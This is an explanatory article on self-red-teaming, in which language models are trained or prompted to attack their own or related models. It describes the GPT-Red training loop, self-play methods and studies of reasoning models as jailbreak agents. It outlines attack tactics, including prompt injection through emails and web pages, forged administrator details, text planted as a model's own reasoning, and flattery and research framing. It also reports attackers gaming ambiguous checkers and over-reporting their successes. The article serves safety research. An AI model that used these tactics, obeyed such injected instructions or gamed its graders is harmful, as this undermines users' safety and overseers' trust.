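# Self-Red-Teaming: When an AI Model Generates Its Own Attacks

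## What does it mean for a model to red-team itself?

Self-red-teaming means using a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to find inputs that defeat the safeguards of that same model or a closely related one. Red teaming in general means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before others do. For example, a bank red-teams its front desk when it pays a consultant to try to talk their way past reception. OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker made from its own models, in July 2026, and Anthropic announced Anvil, an attacker made from its own models, that November.

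*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training exercise that shows the mechanism in a simple form. The operator gives a language model, the target, a PIN and tells it never to reveal the digits. A second model, the attacker, sends the target one message, as an ordinary user could, and the target answers. A short program, the judge, checks whether the answer reveals the PIN. If it doesn't, the attacker reads the answer, revises its message and tries again until it gets the PIN or runs out of tries. The loop is the same when the target is protecting laboratory instructions or the contents of somebody's mailbox, but the judge is much harder to build.

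### The working vocabulary

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse or added safeguards to block. For example, a school's homework helper might refuse to write pupils' essays. A pupil who gets an essay anyway, by asking for a speech in a play, has jailbroken it. Developers care most about refusals on subjects such as biological, chemical and cyber risks, but the methods used to get around them are similar. Wallace and colleagues mention rewording, fictional role-play and indirection.

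In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions from somebody who has no authority to give them. For example, a user asks an assistant for a bread recipe, and the web page it opens contains a line telling AI readers to recommend a certain brand of flour. The assistant then recommends that flour. Even a model that refuses every forbidden request could fall for this, because nobody requested anything forbidden. The injection is indirect when the instruction arrives in third-party material, as it does here. The PIN exercise is a direct prompt injection, in which the user's own message tries to override the operator's orders. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced the company's attacker, includes an example from a live system. The startup Andon Labs had installed an AI agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and GPT-Red got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.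 According to Wallace and colleagues, the successful message included made-up details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

Many products add a safety classifier, a separate filter that checks what goes into a model or what comes out and blocks what looks dangerous. In the school example, it would be a second program that stops any reply resembling a complete essay. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, which the company trained on synthetic examples. An attack on such a product has to get past the filters as well as the model.

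The judge decides whether an attack worked. It may be a person, a program or another model, and the choice can affect the results more than anything else in the experiment. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts. GPT-4, instructed to rate each answer, agreed with the experts 92% of the time, and a judge that looked for keywords agreed 62% of the time. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes, but the keyword judge counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. At those rates, a target that resisted every attack would appear to fail more than half the time under the keyword judge and about one time in twenty under GPT-4.

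An attacker in training will also find errors in the program that checks for breaches. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the target was told to avoid special symbols. The attacker asked, in Chinese, for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program would have marked any reply in Chinese as a breach. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this one.

Attack success rate, the number that most papers lead with, is in its simplest form the share of attacks that the judge counts as successes. For N attacks,

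ASR = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if attack i worked and 0 if it did not. Ten messages to the PIN-keeper, two of which extract the PIN, make a rate of 20%.

### Three meanings of "self"

In the most literal sense, a model red-teams itself when one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) plays both attacker and target. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, using Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Only the prompt differed between the two roles. One prompt had Gopher write questions, and the other had it answer them as a chatbot.

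More often the attacker is a sister model, which starts from the same weights as the target, or those of a closely related model, and is then trained to specialize in attacking. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) started both attacker and target from Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and improved them in alternate rounds. OpenAI also built GPT-Red this way, starting from the weights of GPT-5.5 and training it by self-play, in which attacker and targets learn by playing against each other. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6.

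In the loosest sense, a model red-teams itself when a developer's agent attacks that developer's own products. The main example is Anvil, which Anthropic built on Claude to find holes in the biosecurity, cybersecurity and information security safeguards around Anthropic's models, according to 智东西's Chinese news report *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) adds that Anvil also designs better safeguards. Such a test may break a filter rather than Claude itself. GPT-Red has also attacked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini.

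Self-red-teaming doesn't require introspection. Perez and colleagues designed their method to work without access to the target's internals. GPT-Red sends a limited number of queries and reads the responses, sometimes along with the probabilities the target assigned to its words. An outsider with an account could do much of the same, but without the probabilities.

Using closely related models may even make red-teaming less effective. Perez and colleagues warned that language models pick up biases from their training data, which limit both the attacker and the judge. If the attacker, target and judge all descend from the same data, the attacker could fail to try an unusual kind of input that none of them has learned to associate with danger, and the judge could miss it if someone did try it. A sister model that has trained against many different targets has some protection from this, but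 a single model attacking itself under two prompts has very little.

### Why developers handed the job to models

Human red-teaming is slow and expensive. In one bounty programme, described by 智东西, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a biosecurity classifier. The testers spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours on it. They found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

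The more obvious difference between human and automated red teaming is volume. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's early exercises with human red teamers. In the same year, Perez and colleagues used Gopher to generate half a million questions for a single experiment. Most of those questions were weak, so the raw counts overstate the model's advantage, but each question takes so little effort to generate that the method can still work when most of them fail. Results from human red teaming also vary with the tester's creativity, as a Google DeepMind case study in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023) notes about manual tests of Gopher.

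The models being tested also keep changing. An attacker can reach a simple chatbot only through the chat box, but an agent that browses the web and opens email, files and connected apps takes in text from strangers through all of them. OpenAI gives this as one reason testing has to grow along with the models. Fixing a model also changes where it is weak, so testing this year's version with last year's attacks reveals little. Diao and colleagues designed their alternating rounds to address that problem. Models also get harder for people to break. Ganguli and colleagues found that among models trained on human feedback, the larger ones were more difficult to red team.

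Another motive for self-red-teaming has more to do with training than testing. Developers train models to resist attacks by showing them examples and rewarding them for resisting. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model trained on a small set of human-written attacks learns to resist those particular patterns but remains vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. OpenAI wanted new attacks faster than any human team could write them.

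Developers still use human testers. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a process in which subject experts first probe a model by hand and work out what a threat looks like, and a language model then turns their inputs into hundreds or thousands of variations. OpenAI also plans to keep using human and third-party red teams alongside GPT-Red.

### The history up to 2024

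The early results are only of historical interest because they come from models far weaker than today's, but the basic design and several of its problems date from that work.

In February 2022, Perez and colleagues described a method in which one model generates test inputs, the target model replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies. Before they refined the attacker, its half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. They then tried three ways to improve it: showing it examples of questions that had worked, training it further on such questions, and using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but the attacker did this by repeating one successful trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A milder setting, which penalised the attacker for straying too far from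 ordinary text, produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries.

In that work the target model did not change. In 2023 researchers began to train the target as well, over several rounds. One such method, MART, by Ge and colleagues, updated the attacker and target together and trained the target on its own safe replies, according to Diao and colleagues. Another 2023 paper, by Ma and colleagues, treated the contest as a game between models over many rounds, and Wallace and colleagues count it among the closest forerunners of GPT-Red. By June 2024 Anthropic was describing its own loop, in which one model generates attacks, the company trains a model to resist them, and the cycle repeats.

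In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI addressed the problem of repetitive attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how they first had a capable general model list many goals, each a kind of forbidden advice to try to obtain. They then trained a separate attacker by reinforcement learning to pursue each goal, rewarding it for attacks that were varied as well as successful.

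### Why a success rate needs a budget

Suppose an attack works 0.1% of the time and each try is independent. The chance that all n tries fail is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for ten tries and 94% for 2,800. A person typing by hand might give up long before 2,800 tries, but a program can send that many messages unattended. A system that is nearly safe against a person can therefore be very likely to fail against a program.

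A success rate means little without the attack budget, which is the number of queries or the amount of computing power, money or time available to the attacker. It also depends on what is being measured. Wallace and colleagues report both the share of test cases in which at least one attack worked and the average success rate over all attempts. Only the first necessarily rises or stays the same as the attacker makes more attempts. OpenAI's announcement uses the average when it reports a 0.05% success rate for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,400 attempts.

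Real tries are not independent, however, so the formula can overstate or understate how easily a system breaks. Suppose one test case in a thousand breaks every time and the other 999 never do. The average success rate over attempts is again 0.1%, but more tries will never break the 999, so the formula makes the system look much weaker than it is. It can make the system look stronger than it is when an attacker learns from its failures. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made separate tries with one that saw the result of each query before writing the next. With the same number of queries, the second attacker broke more cases, and the gap grew as the number of queries increased.

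The attack success rate also depends on the attacker's skill. In Diao and colleagues' experiment, after the target model had been through three rounds of training, about 3% of the first attacker's prompts succeeded against it, compared with 74% of those from the fourth and last attacker. Either figure alone could be accurately reported as the success rate of attacks on that model.

Anyone who claims that models now attack AI systems better than people do has to state what resources each side had and who judged the results. If the claim is true, a developer that builds such a model also has a tool for breaking its own safeguards, and has to consider the harm that tool could do if others used it or if it made mistakes. Someone must also decide who may run it and who may see its findings.

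## How is a model trained to attack itself?

Self-play turns red teaming into a game between two players. After each exchange, reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to write messages like those that worked, and the target more likely to write replies like those that resisted attack. DeepMind's AlphaZero similarly learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself. Self-play is useful for red teaming because the opponent keeps improving. If the target is fixed, training does little to push the attacker to find new attacks once one message works.

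The game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Write x for the attack, y for the reply and r(x, y) for the target's score. The attacker's score is then −r(x, y), and training looks for

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(x, y)].

Here π_A and π_D are the policies of the attacker and the target (the defender), and E is the average over exchanges. A policy gives the probability that a player writes any given message. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player could do better by changing only its own.

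### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in June 2025. It uses one set of weights as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role.

Each round starts from a seed request, and half of the seeds are harmful. The attacker has to rewrite a harmful seed, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, to disguise its intent without changing it. It has to rewrite a harmless seed, such as a request for a program that reads public government files, so that it looks suspicious but is still harmless. Without the harmless seeds, the target could win by refusing everything.

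Before each message, both players write private reasoning that their opponent can't see. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The target gains points for a harmless reply and loses as many for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's rewards are the reverse, so it also gains points when the target refuses a harmless request. Smaller rewards encourage both players to follow the required format and the attacker to stay faithful to its seed. Because one model receives opposite signals from its two roles, Liu and colleagues rescale the rewards separately for each role, a step they found critical.

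The Self-RedTeam researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained an attacker against a target that never changed. That attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's attacks. Self-RedTeam's attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure that compares the meanings of sentences.

The targets improved too, though they remained easy to break. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, self-play cut the share of attacks that worked on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks lowered it to 50.5%. Against X-Teaming, a method in which GPT-4o plans an attack over several messages, self-play lowered the success rate only from 76% to 66%.

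The private reasoning seems to have improved the attacks more than the target's resistance. Self-play without it produced the least varied attacks of any method compared, but the Qwen2.5-14B trained this way was about as hard to break as the one trained with private reasoning. Attacks from one benchmark worked 3.1% of the time on the model trained without private reasoning and 4.6% on the model trained with it. On another benchmark, the rates were 8.2% and 4.0%. More varied attacks don't automatically make the target safer, at least on benchmarks like these.

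### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the target gives a safe reply to every possible attack. A talk about the work, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, presents this as a step toward a provably safe model.

The theorem assumes that an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores 0 or more, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the players are at equilibrium, but the target gives an unsafe reply to some message x₀. The attacker could send x₀ every time and hold the target's average score to −1. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the target's average must already be −1. But then the target could raise its average to 0 by refusing everything. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, where neither player can improve its score by changing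 strategy, so no such message exists.

The theorem describes the end point of training, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee training will get there. "Safe" means only that the judge gives a reply a score of 0 or more, so a dangerous reply that the judge misses still counts as safe.

Another gap arises because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose that half the time the target answers a question about cleaning products with safe and useful advice, worth 1, and half the time with dangerous advice, worth −1. Its average on that question is 0. If the attacker can already hold the target to 0 with other messages, it gains nothing by asking about cleaning products. Since the question never comes up, the target loses nothing by continuing to give dangerous advice half the time. *MAGIC* (2026), which describes a game between a separate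 attacker and target, rules this out with a stricter kind of equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the target has to give its best reply to every possible message, including those the attacker never sends.

### A toy game with two attacks

A small example shows how much the option to refuse matters. Suppose there are only two attacks, A and B, and the target can guard against only one, which it must choose before it knows which attack is coming. It loses 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

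If the target guards against A with probability p, attack A gets through with probability 1 − p and attack B with probability p. The attacker will pick the attack that is more likely to get through, so the target does best with p = 1/2. By the same reasoning, the attacker should choose between A and B at random with equal probability. At equilibrium, half of all attacks get through.

The target could refuse every request, just as the shopkeeper could lock both doors and stay closed. No attack would get through, but the target would lose c in usefulness.

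| The target's loss | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard against A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard against B | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse everything | c | c |

If the target refuses with probability q and otherwise guards at random, its average loss is qc + (1 − q)/2, where c is the loss from a refusal. When c is below 1/2, the loss falls as q rises, so the target always refuses. When c is above 1/2, it never refuses. At equilibrium, a target with c = 0.1 is completely safe but useless because it refuses every request, while a target with c = 0.6 answers every request and half of the attacks succeed.

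The theorem's proof requires that the target do better by refusing than by being attacked. Here that is true only when c is below 1/2, and in that case the target is safe because it is useless.

Researchers at King's College London, Oxford and Sussex make a similar point about the full game in *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026). They consider an attacker that sends only messages to which no reply can score above 0. A target that always refuses can't do better against this attacker, and no other attacker can lower its score, so the pair is at equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the target refuses malicious requests and answers all others as helpfully as it can. Both targets are safe, but the one that always refuses isn't useful. A developer can't tell which one training has produced just from knowing that it has converged.

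In practice, Self-RedTeam discourages blanket refusal by including harmless seeds and penalizing the target for refusing them. But this changes the game to which the theorem applies. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat "must not refuse benign queries" as a limit on the target's policies and claim that the theorem still holds as stated. However, their proof has the target switch to refusing everything, which the limit forbids. The argument can be repaired if the target can instead switch to a policy that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one. This assumes the target can tell the two apart however well the attacker disguises them, and most of the difficulty is in building such a target.

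### Can a model go easy on itself?

La Malfa and colleagues also object to using the same weights for both players. Training nudges a model's weights in whatever direction raises its score. When the attacker is a separate model, a nudge that improves the target leaves the attacker as it was, and it has to find something new. When both are the same model, the nudge changes the attacker as well. For a small step of size η,

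J_A(θ + η g_D) ≈ J_A(θ) + η (g_A · g_D),

where θ stands for the shared weights, J_A is the attacker's expected score, and g_A and g_D are the directions that would most quickly improve the attacker and the target. If those directions point opposite ways, the product g_A · g_D is negative, and every improvement to the target makes the attacker worse. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model then drifts into a stagnant compromise, which they call self-consistency, and its attacks stop putting real pressure on its defences.

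The formula shows that the roles can interfere with each other, but only experiments can show how much. La Malfa and colleagues froze a base model and gave each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that training one role could not alter the other. They then tested their attackers and Self-RedTeam's on the original, untrained model, with 100 harmful requests each. At 3 billion parameters, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded 35% of the time and Self-RedTeam's 18%. At 7 billion, the rates were 24% and 9%. When each method's attacker faced the other method's target, the adapter attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 18% at 7 billion, while Self-RedTeam's succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes.

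The defensive advantage shrank as the models grew. The 3-billion-parameter target with its own adapter was clearly harder to break than Self-RedTeam's. Results were mixed at 7 billion, and at 14 billion Self-RedTeam's target resisted attacks better on four of five tests of harmful requests. The Self-RedTeam models in this comparison also look weaker than the originals. La Malfa and colleagues reported a 66.1% failure rate on disguised requests for the 14-billion version, while Liu and colleagues reported 37.2% on the same benchmark. If sharing weights does weaken the attacker, this may harm the target mostly in small models.

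*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) describes Safety Self-Play, a system in which one model plays both attacker and target. A judge gives each reply a score s from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. The attacker earns (s − 1)/4 and the target earns (5 − s)/4, so the two rewards always add up to 1. The paper found that a shared model worked better than two separate ones.

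Wang and colleagues add a pool of past failures to the loop. It stores goals the attacker made no progress on and attacks that worked on the target. The model later practises on cases from the pool, mainly those with the lowest scores and those it has seldom revisited. A case leaves the pool once the model handles it well.

Without the pool, each player's reward swung around 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to each player adapting to its latest opponent and forgetting what it had learned before. With the pool, both rewards tended to rise. In any new exchange, one player's gain is still the other's loss, so both averages can rise only because of the old cases. The rise is therefore weaker evidence about new attacks than it might seem.

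The trained targets resisted standard attacks very well. PAIR, a method in which a model keeps refining its prompt, succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B 80.4% of the time and against the trained version 2.4% of the time. When Wang and colleagues split the attacker and target roles between two models, the rate was 6.9%, and the split version did worse on all four models they tested, against all six kinds of attack. Qwen also lost some general ability in training, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.5 to 72.6.

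This is evidence against the idea that one model in both roles must collapse, but it is not conclusive because neither team tested the other's setup. Wang and colleagues compared one model with two complete models, while La Malfa and colleagues used small adapters on a frozen base. The memory of failures may also protect a shared model from the stagnation La Malfa and colleagues describe, since it keeps bringing back attacks that once worked.

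### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker can also collapse into repeating the same trick, even without shared weights. Gopher's attacker did this in 2022 with the word "invisible". *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) attributes this repetition to the rewards. Once an attacker has found messages that score highly, trying anything else usually lowers its score. Even GFlowNets, a training method meant to sample many kinds of successful attack, tended to settle on easy ones. One attacker trained this way produced several questions that all asked for somebody's home address.

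Yun and colleagues address this by repeatedly removing the attacker's easy successes. They train the attacker for a while, collect the messages that worked, and teach the target to refuse them. They then reset the attacker to its original weights, so that it doesn't fall back on old attacks, and train it against the improved target. They save all the messages and use them at the end to train the final target. The diversity of the attacks levelled off after about five rounds.

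Targets trained on attacks from a GFlowNet with this procedure blocked 99.7% of messages from all the attack methods in the study, compared with 91.0% for targets trained on attacks from the same GFlowNet method without it. The procedure's attacks also helped protect other models. Messages collected against a model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the share of attacks that a 70-billion-parameter Llama blocked to 99.3%, compared with 70.5% for the ordinary GFlowNet's messages. The extra rounds added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a 22.5-hour training run.

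The headline result of *Active Attacks* is an improvement in "cross-attack success" from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. The new attacker broke the ordinary GFlowNet's target 31.28% of the time, while the ordinary attacker broke the new target 0.07% of the time. Because both the attacker and the target differ, the ratio reflects a stronger defence as well as a stronger attack. The attacks in the study were also mostly plain harmful questions to small models, a much easier test than getting past the safeguards of a frontier system.

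An attacker's attacks may become less varied even when its target keeps learning. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to attack Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, updating the two in alternation and rewarding the attacker only for success. Tava measured diversity by how much the attacks on the same goal differed in meaning. In two of the three runs, the attacks at first became more varied. But after 24 updates, all three runs had lost more than a third of the untrained attacker's diversity, while success against the untrained target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The attacker and target shared no weights, so separating them, as La Malfa and colleagues recommend, isn't enough to prevent repetition.

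When the attacker repeats itself, the target can learn less. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), another study that trains the two together, stops training the target once the attacker's reward levels off, because further training risks fitting the target to a narrow set of attack strategies.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Liu and colleagues could run most of their experiments in two to four hours on four graphics processors. OpenAI applied the same basic idea at the scale of a frontier model. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models, and they call this the largest documented safety training run.

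Suppose the target is an assistant that has to plan a party from a user's emails, and the attacker controls one of those emails. Each round of training has seven steps.

1. OpenAI's training software picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a target model to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, here the body of one email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the assistant to send the guest list to a stranger. It also shows the attacker some of what a realistic adversary might know, such as the user's latest request.
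3. The attacker drafts an email, tries it on the target and revises it, until it is satisfied or runs out of time. The software throws away these trial runs and keeps only the final email.
4. The software checks that the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack scores 0.
5. It puts the email in place and lets the target carry on with the party from that point.
6. It scores both players.
7. It updates both models by reinforcement learning.

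The attacker runs the trials in step 3 through a query tool. It saves its draft in a file and sends the tool the file's location. The tool runs the target on the draft and returns what the target did, along with comments from judge models. Because the draft is in a file, the attacker can change one line without rewriting the rest, or write a short program that generates many versions. In the exercise with the secret PIN, GPT-Red learned to use its queries to narrow down the digits in stages. When OpenAI gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same tool, GPT-Red tended to use it more, and it succeeded more often for the same number of queries.

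Step 4 is there because an attacker can score well by cheating. It might alter part of the system that no outsider could reach, or return a web page in a format that the real tool would never produce. Programs and language models check for such violations. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also rejects messages that don't resemble a plausible conversation. It also rejects messages that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for, say, a translation, since a successful reply would give the user no new information.

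In prompt injection tasks like the party, the attacker earns its reward if the attack is valid and achieves the goal. The target earns its reward only if it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. An assistant that refused to open any emails would keep the guest list safe but earn no reward, because it wouldn't finish the task. Both players can therefore fail in the same round, and their rewards usually aren't opposites. This means the game isn't strictly zero-sum, so the equilibrium theorem doesn't cover it.

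Jailbreak tasks are closer to a standard adversarial game. A rubric scores how close the target's answer is to the most harmful answer possible, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the target tries to lower it.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so it could reason, write code and use tools before it learned to attack. OpenAI mixed ordinary training tasks into the run so that GPT-Red would stay honest and good at following instructions.

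In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues tested whether self-play was worth using by training some targets against a fixed attacker, some against a fixed attacker with the query tool, and some by self-play. The self-play targets improved fastest and became the most robust. The attackers also seemed to retain what they had learned. Later versions were better than earlier ones at breaking targets from almost every stage of training, which would be unlikely if the attacker and target were just cycling through the same strategies.

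### One opponent or many

At first OpenAI trained its attacker against a single target, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many targets, especially ones with different strengths, prevented this.

The toy game helps explain why. Suppose there is only one target, and it is currently guarding against attack A. The attacker wins every round by sending B and gains nothing by varying its approach. If the target learns to guard against B, the attacker can switch to sending A every time. At equilibrium it would choose between them at random, but at any given moment training rewards whichever attack is working better. Now suppose there are two targets, one guarding against A and the other against B. An attacker that always sends B wins only half its rounds. It could win them all if it could find out which target it was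 facing and choose the right attack.

A varied population of targets probably works best together with the query tool. If the attacker couldn't tell the targets apart, its best strategy would be to find an attack that worked on most of them and use it every time. In one test, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks often worked on only some of them, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to its opponent. There is little other evidence on variety. OpenAI describes the runs with a single target as preliminary and doesn't quantify how they differed from runs with varied targets. Its judgement that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse rests largely on people reading them. However, GPT-Red later outperformed human red teamers on tasks unlike those in its training, which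 would be surprising if it had learned only one kind of attack.

This only partly answers the criticism by La Malfa and colleagues. GPT-Red and its targets are separate models, so improving a target can't directly weaken the attacker. But OpenAI avoided the problem of shared weights without testing how serious it is, so GPT-Red's success doesn't answer the criticism of systems in which one model plays both roles. The population addresses repetition, which Tava found even between separate models.

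Training against a population of targets also can't make attacks more varied if all the targets share a weakness. One of GPT-Red's strongest attacks presents planted text as the target's own earlier reasoning, and Wallace and colleagues report that it works reliably on a wide range of models. An attacker gains little by looking for alternatives to such an attack until some of its targets learn to resist it.

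## Can a model find strong attacks without being trained to?

GPT-Red's skill came partly from its training as an attacker and partly from GPT-5.5, the general model it started from. If skill at attacking is a by-product of general ability, each new model will tend to be a better attacker than the last, whether or not its developer intends it. If it depends instead on methods that people have written down, models should be good at repeating known attacks but poor at finding new kinds.

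### Reasoning models with written instructions

The simplest test is to tell one model to jailbreak another, without further supervision. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) did this with four reasoning models, which work through a problem privately before they answer. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, and the nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Each attacker held a ten-message conversation with each target about each of 70 harmful requests, in areas such as cybercrime and weapons.

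Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored every reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a jailbreak, and the judges were to reserve it for guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores closely matched the judges' averages. However, the judges agreed only moderately with each other on exact scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target in the study.

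The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as broken if any of the four attackers got a reply that scored a 5 from any of the nine targets, so the attackers had 36 conversations to break each request. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, they would break about 98% of the requests (1 − 0.9³⁶ ≈ 0.977). Few individual replies scored a 5. Even for cybercrime, where the attackers did best, only 7.9% did.

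Results varied widely by model. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 drew a reply with the top score of 5 from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker such a reply on 90% of the requests, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on two of the 70. With so few successes, the rate for Claude 4 Sonnet is uncertain, and the August 2025 preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8%.

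The researchers also sent the 70 requests directly to the targets, to check whether they would give harmful answers without an attack. Even DeepSeek-V3, the most compliant target, gave a top-scoring answer to only 4% of the requests. The researchers then used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers, as an attacker with the same instructions as the others, and only four of 900 replies scored a 5. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so comparing the two as attackers mostly isolates the effect of reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to the attacks.

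Being a reasoning model isn't enough to make a model a strong attacker. Qwen3 235B is one, but the replies it obtained had an average harm score of 0.55, compared with 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3 on a smaller set of requests. Qwen3's messages often revealed its plan to the target, and it sometimes confused the attacker and target roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

The attackers' success also depended heavily on human-written instructions, which explained how to attack over several messages, how to handle refusals and what kinds of persuasion to try. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't appear able to succeed. The most common tactics were flattery, in 85% of the attackers' messages, and an educational or research framing, in 69%. The attackers were good at carrying out tactics over a whole conversation, but the tactics largely matched those in the instructions,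 and Hagendorff and colleagues saw "little additional creativity".

When the researchers attached a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received, only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages produced a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 apparently had few other effective tactics once gradual persuasion stopped working. The researchers didn't test whether the reminder also made the targets less helpful.

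### Jailbreaking a model so that it jailbreaks others

Many models refuse to act as attackers. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) worked around this in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* by jailbreaking the attacking model first. An experienced human red teamer at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, wrote a conversation that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help. The same conversation worked on most of the other models they tried, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

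The attacker then worked in rounds, each time planning an attack, holding a conversation with the target and reviewing what had gone wrong. It could still read its earlier failures when it planned the next attempt. It had up to ten rounds to succeed with a strategy of its own choice. If it failed, it tried eight strategies from human red teamers, with up to ten rounds for each, so it could hold as many as 90 conversations about a single request.

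GPT-4o judged each conversation and gave the attacker feedback. For the final count, o3 rechecked the apparent successes using instructions the attacker never saw. The researchers had originally let attackers judge their own attempts, but the attackers reported too many successes.

On 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o 97.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to jailbreak. The best attacking model against it, o3, succeeded on 60.5% of the requests, and the best existing attack methods did better.

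General ability partly made up for a lack of human guidance. Reasoning models learned from their failures faster, but models without reasoning could also become strong attackers if they were given the human strategies. Those strategies helped most against the harder target. None of the attackers found a useful attack in the first round, before seeing the target respond.

Kritz and colleagues also had models attack copies of themselves on 50 requests, using only strategies that the models chose. Over 12 months of model releases, the success rate rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. This is some of the better evidence that attacking skill grows as a by-product of general ability, but the success rate doesn't show whether a model that breaks itself more often is a better attacker or a weaker target. The conversation that recruited the attackers also included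 broad guidance on jailbreaking, so they had some help.

A model that fails to attack under one set of instructions may succeed under another. Kritz and colleagues couldn't use DeepSeek-R1 because it interpreted the harmful request as one to carry out itself, and refused. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, it was the most successful attacker. GPT-4o couldn't red-team with similar prompting in the first version of Kritz and colleagues' work, according to Scale AI's summary, but it was among the models that worked in the second version. Kritz and colleagues reasonably call their results a lower bound on what each model could do.

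Newer models have since replaced the attackers and targets in both studies. OpenAI, for instance, had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 by July 2026. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well today's products would resist attack, though the comparisons between attackers are still useful. Researchers have also changed the task they give models, from writing persuasive messages in 2025 to doing attack research by early 2026.

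### Coding agents that improve attack algorithms

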